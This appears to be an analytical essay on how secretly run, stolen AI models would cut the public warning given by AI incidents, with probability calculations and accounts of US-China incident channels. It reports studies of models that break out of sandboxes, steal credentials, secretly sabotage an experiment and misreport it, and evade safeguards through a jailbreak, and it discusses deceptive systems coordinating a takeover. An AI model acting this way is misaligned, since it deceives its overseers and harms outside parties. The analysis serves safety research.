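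A legal duty to report would not necessarily lead to a public notice. Existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena, and some restrict what a state can share about companies' internal use of models. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to pass information to other countries under confidentiality agreements. A company's report of stolen weights could therefore reach EU authorities and then the US government without the public hearing of it.

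The federal government's review of new models is unlikely to fill the gap. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners, but a thief would not be planning such a release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that developers should have to disclose sufficiently powerful systems at any stage of development. Officials would then know more about unreleased models in American companies, and so about what there was to steal, but a foreign agency would not disclose its stolen copy.

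### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments can also warn each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel. The announcement also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

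Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about where the threshold might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the pump company were in one of these countries and the agency in the other, Triolo's threshold would cover the break-in and Chan's probably would not. Many warning shots do little damage, so a high threshold would exclude most of them.

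Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, since a government can't pass on what it doesn't know. If the incident happened at a secret agency, its director would have to tell the officials who run the channel, and they might not be cleared to know that the programme exists.

Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that they also expected to exchange advice on testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) said the governments planned to set up the channel, and a second article the next day said they were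 still developing it. By the end of November neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. It is unclear which country's model a stolen one would count as. If a Chinese agency lost control of a stolen American model, warning the U.S. would mean admitting the theft, so China would probably do so only to head off a disaster or retaliation.

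The American government might also prefer to keep such a warning secret. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A country will probably admit less if it expects its admissions to become public. Confidentiality could therefore help the channel prevent a war, but leave the public less informed. As a compromise, the two governments could publish a summary later without naming the country or the programme, but they have not announced any plan to do so.

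When Trump and Xi met again in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The public learned of it because Bessent brought it up in a television interview.

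## How much warning would be lost if other models still ran in the open?

If an intelligence agency secretly ran a stolen model, companies would keep running theirs openly, and some of their incidents would still become public. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much warning would be left. Its rates are all illustrative, because nobody knows how often covertly run models misbehave.

### What a quiet year can show

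Suppose an AI programme has an average of L incidents of misaligned behaviour a year, and each becomes public with probability p. If the incidents are independent, the number that become public in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of chance events in a fixed period, with mean L × p. The chance of a year with no public incidents is then e^(−Lp), where e is about 2.718.

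The chance of a year without public incidents is about 5 per cent when L × p equals 3. Such a year therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, any L above 3/p. That limit is 6 incidents a year if p is 0.5, but 150 if p is 0.02.

Medical researchers use the same number in their "rule of three". If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. Outsiders don't know how thoroughly anyone is looking for problems in a secret AI programme, or how many agents it runs. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10 per cent of them is much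 weaker evidence.

A fairly safe programme might have one incident a year and a dangerous one 20. A silent year favours the safe programme by about 13,000 to 1 if p is 0.5, but by only 1.5 to 1 if p is 0.02. In the second case, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still put the chance that the programme is dangerous at 41 per cent. It would take 25 silent years with p at 0.02 to provide as much evidence as one silent year with p at 0.5.

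### Moving 30 of 100 incidents out of sight

Suppose next that AI models cause 100 incidents a year worldwide, all at open operators, where the probability p that an incident becomes public is 0.5. About 50 become public. If 30 of the 100 happen at covert operators instead, where p is 0.02, an average of 35 of the open operators' 70 incidents and 0.6 of the covert operators' 30 become public, so the total falls to about 36.

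The public would still hear of an incident about every ten days. But covert operators would cause 30 per cent of all incidents and less than 2 per cent of the public ones, and in 55 per cent of years the public would hear of none of theirs. People might not notice the fall in public incidents, since a yearly count that averages 50 typically varies by about seven. If they did, they could easily conclude that AI had become safer.

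Thirty-six incidents show that agents cheat or break out of sandboxes nearly as well as 50 do. The loss matters more for rare, serious incidents. In an online discussion when GPT-3 was new, an alignment researcher guessed a 90 per cent chance of a warning comparable to a crime, such as an AI embezzling money, a 60 per cent chance of one that did major damage, and a 20 per cent chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. The researcher assumed that progress would be gradual and that nobody would solve the problem first. If these guesses are roughly right, open operators will probably supply plenty of small warnings, but there may be only one or two big ones, and a covert operator might have them.

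### When the assumptions fail

Outsiders would have to guess p, and even slight doubt about it greatly weakens the evidence from silence. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that p is 0.5, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.02. A silent year then favours the safe programme by only about 10 to 1, because a dangerous programme that was good at keeping secrets would often be silent too. Silence is also evidence of secrecy, so someone who began with even odds on whether the programme was safe and on which value of p was right would end the silent year 73 per cent sure that p was 0.02.

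Drug regulators face a similar problem because doctors and patients report only some of the side effects they see. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Incidents are often not independent either, because one badly built test environment can cause several. Suppose the dangerous programme's 20 incidents a year come in bursts of five, with an average of four bursts a year, and each burst becomes public or stays hidden as a whole. If p is 0.5, an average of ten incidents a year still become public, but the chance of a year with no public incidents rises from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 7.

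| What outsiders believe | Odds that a silent year gives in favour of the safe programme |
|---|---|
| p is 0.5 | About 13,000 to 1 |
| p is probably 0.5, with a 10 per cent chance of 0.02 | About 10 to 1 |
| p is 0.5, but the dangerous programme's incidents come in bursts of five | About 4.5 to 1 |
| p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.02 | About 2.4 to 1 |
| p is 0.02 | About 1.5 to 1 |

Dependence can also help outsiders, but only if they find a first incident, which may then lead them to others, as it did with OpenAI's agents.

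Finally, the calculation counts a brief sandbox escape the same as an attack that shuts down a hospital. A serious incident has more victims and attracts more investigators, so it is more likely to become public. Suppose one of the covert operators' 30 incidents is serious, with a p of 0.3, and the other 29 are minor, with a p of 0.01. On average, about 0.6 incidents would still become public, but half of those would be serious. The public would tend to hear about covertly run models only after they had done serious damage, and would miss most of the minor incidents that could have warned of it.

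### Doesn't the developer still have the same weights?

After a theft, the developer still has the original model and probably runs it much more than the thief runs the copy. If the model tends to cheat or break out of sandboxes, the developer's incidents and tests should show it. The public would then lose very little warning from the thief's secrecy, because the hidden incidents would mostly have shown people what they already knew.

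This objection is right about any fault that both copies have. If a fault causes two incidents a year at an open developer with a p of 0.5, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one becomes public within the year. If it causes two a year only at a covert operator with a p of 0.02, the chance is 4 per cent. The amount of warning lost therefore depends heavily on how many of the copy's faults the original shares.

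Alignment researchers have debated the broader question of whether future advanced AI systems will all be about equally aligned. One argued that they will, because training a system costs so much more than running it that most organisations will use copies of a few systems. Even a state that insists on building its own, this researcher argued, will follow a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. A critic replied that systems with the same algorithms can still differ in the data used to adapt them to particular tasks, and that alignment depends heavily on this later training. The first researcher thought later training matters only until a model is capable enough. After that, in this view, adapting the model mostly directs it to something it can already do, which doesn't change whether it is trying to do what people want.

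If the first researcher is right, openly run models are a good guide to covertly run ones, perhaps even to a model that a secret programme trained from scratch. But the same researcher also concluded that nearly identical deceptive systems could coordinate, wait until they were likely to succeed and then act together. In that case neither the open copies nor the covert ones would give any warning beforehand, so secrecy would make little difference.

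The critic still expected warnings, for example from a deceptive system that tried a plan unlikely to work because its operator was about to replace it. A stolen model could face a similar threat if the thief meant to retrain it. It would then have a reason to act early that the developer's copy lacked, but nobody outside the thief's operation would be able to see the warning.

### What further training does to a model

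Experiments suggest that a little further training can greatly change a model's alignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The altered model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

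What the thief trains the model to do would matter. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on secure code, or on examples in which the user asked for the insecure code for a purpose such as teaching, it did not become broadly misaligned. Nor did models that they trained only to stop refusing harmful requests. A thief who merely removed a model's refusals might therefore make it more obedient rather than unruly. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the training matters. An intelligence agency might train its copy to write code for attacking other computers, and it is hard to say whether the model would take the agency's intention to be malicious.

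A second experiment is closer to what happened in 2026. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) further trained a large Claude model at Anthropic on 80 sets of tasks in which they knew it could cheat. The training rewarded the model for its results, so it often rewarded cheating. In simulations based on that year's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get the answers. The starting version never made an unauthorised attack. A developer that ran only the starting version would learn nothing about these attacks from its own incidents. A thief could produce something like the altered version by accident, because it takes considerable effort to design training tasks that a capable model can't cheat in.

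Not every model responds so strongly. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated an earlier Anthropic experiment of this kind with openly published models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models usually learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. One of the worst scored 12.8 per cent for misalignment overall, mostly because of a single test in which it framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. In one version of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned. However, a thief could weaken a model's safety even without bad data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that training on harmless examples can have this effect.

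Some of this research supports the objection by suggesting that an altered model's faults draw on something already present in the original. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that harmful training in four unrelated fields drew on the same small part of one model's internal activity, which existed before the training. Blocking that part during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and boosting it in the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the original model's internal activity on the test questions helped to predict how misaligned its answers would be after further training.

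A remedy developed on one model can also work on another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial data. The researchers had found a way to push the original model's internal activity towards honesty. The same push cut the altered model's rate of misaligned answers by about half and made that model more honest than the original had been.

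A developer that closely examined its own copy of the stolen model might therefore foresee some of the faults that the thief's training could bring out. But it would have to guess what training the thief had done, and finding that a fault could appear is much weaker evidence than observing it.

### The same weights in different hands

Even without changing a stolen model's weights, a thief may see behaviour that the developer doesn't. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got around the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its instructions and convincing it that it was in a sandbox. The model then produced dangerous material without further prompting and helped set up a second assistant with even fewer limits. Because Kimi's weights are public, people could do this on their own machines without Moonshot knowing.

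Covertly run models would also do different tasks. The model that Qi and colleagues trained misbehaved in tests where something was clearly scoring its work, but seemed aligned otherwise. A developer watching its model answer customers' questions might never see a fault that appeared within days at an agency that scored its AI agents on how many documents they obtained. Weaker monitoring lets a model's familiar tendencies go further, though it doesn't create new ones. The same escape attempt might be contained in a company's sandbox but reach an outside hospital's computers if it happened at the agency.

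The two copies also become less alike over time. After an incident, the developer may retrain or replace its model, while the thief's copy keeps the old fault. And if the thief stole a model the developer never released, outsiders can't test the original. The objection is therefore strongest soon after the theft of a model already on sale, if the thief hasn't altered it. It weakens as the thief retrains the copy or uses it for unusual work.

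### Could laboratory tests replace the missing incidents?

Researchers can also look for dangerous behaviour without waiting for an incident. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated jobs where misbehaviour would do harm. They call the results "early warning signs" and stress that these were not real incidents. In one simulation, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory worked on an experiment it had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly nullified the experiment by replacing the data it depended on with zeros, then reported that the experiment had gone well. The model interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did.

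Such tests provide much of the information that incidents lack. The researchers knew exactly what they had told the model, repeated the scenario and published the transcripts. Similar behavior occurs in real use. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer because he had rejected its code.

But a clean result can be weak evidence that a model is safe, for the same reason as a silent year. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The ten models without covert sabotage completed 200 runs between them, which would lower the limit to about 1.5 per cent if they all behaved alike, but Gemini's result shows how much models can differ. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody had found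 a scenario in which it would misbehave.

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output described the situation as a possible test. Gemini hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it hid the interference.

Even thorough tests can miss a problem if they cover the wrong situations. Qi and colleagues found that the usual alignment tests barely showed anything wrong with their model, although it took part in attacks in all their simulations of recent incidents. They based those simulations on reports from the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Hugging Face. If the operators had kept those incidents secret, the researchers might not have known what to simulate. Tests can replace some incidents as evidence, but they partly depend on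 other incidents becoming public.

Developers could make tests more useful here by altering copies of their own models as a thief might, much as Qi and colleagues did. Such tests would show what could go wrong in a secret programme, but not what had gone wrong or how often.

Tests are probably worse at replacing the political effect of incidents. In the debate about how alike AI systems will be, the first researcher compared a laboratory finding to studying reactor meltdowns in a lab, which is not the same as having Chernobyl as an example. The critic thought a test could be enough if it led experts to agree and someone could explain the danger simply to politicians. After all, a harmless video of an AI playing a boat-racing game had become a standard illustration of what happens when developers reward the wrong thing, though one specialist found the point "blindingly obvious". But the people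 the video influenced already worked on AI.

### Openness can look like danger

Voluntary disclosure can make a careful operator look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. A developer that publishes its weights can observe far less of the misuse of its model, so it has much less to disclose. Someone who relied only on announcements might conclude that Claude was the more dangerous model.

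Suppose, for illustration, that covert operators run a tenth of the world's agents and cause 30 of the 100 yearly incidents. They would then cause nearly four times as many incidents per agent as open operators. But 35 of the open operators' incidents become public, compared with only 0.6 of the covert operators'. Judged by public incidents alone, open operators would look more than six times as dangerous per agent.

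Companies might disclose fewer incidents, or look less hard for them, if they expected disclosure to drive away customers or attract regulation. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.3 for the open operators, the public would miss another 14 incidents a year, about as many as it missed when 30 incidents moved to covert operators. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is in AI, and a company may suffer more if others expose an incident than if it discloses the incident itself. Regulators could reduce the effect by asking companies how many runs they had reviewed as well as how many incidents they had found.

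### A rival that nobody can see

Suspicion of a secret programme could also weaken the response to the warnings that remain, even if no such programme exists. Suppose an American company has an alarming incident and the government considers ordering a pause. On made-up figures, the pause would prevent 10 units of harm from accidents, but if a rival was secretly pressing ahead, falling behind it would cause 30. The pause would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a rival was below one in three. Officials who put it at 40 per cent would reject the pause however clearly they understood the incident.

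They would find it hard to rule the rival out. If p is 0.02, even a rival with 20 incidents a year would have no public incidents in two years out of three, so a year without one favours the view that no rival exists by only 1.5 to 1. Secrecy also makes the rival look more formidable, because outsiders may hear about its progress but not that it keeps losing control of its agents. News of one such failure could weaken the case for racing.

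If the rival is running a stolen American model, an incident at the American company is also evidence about the rival's copy, which gives both governments a reason to talk. The fear of falling behind mainly threatens pauses and limits on capability, and should do less harm to measures that don't slow development much, such as stronger sandboxes and better protection of weights.

### If a covert incident comes out

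One exposed covert incident might alarm people more than several voluntary disclosures, with some justification. If operators publish half of their incidents, each public one represents about two in total, but if only one in 50 covert incidents is exposed, each exposed one represents about 50. Someone who knew both probabilities would give an exposed covert incident 25 times the weight of a disclosed one. On average, this would exactly make up for the fall from 50 public incidents to 36.

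In practice nobody would know the probabilities. An exposed incident might be unusually serious, and so a poor guide to the rest, and much of the alarm might be about the theft or the lying rather than the model. The warnings would also be more uneven than the average suggests. In most years no covert incident would become public, and people would have no sign that anything was missing.
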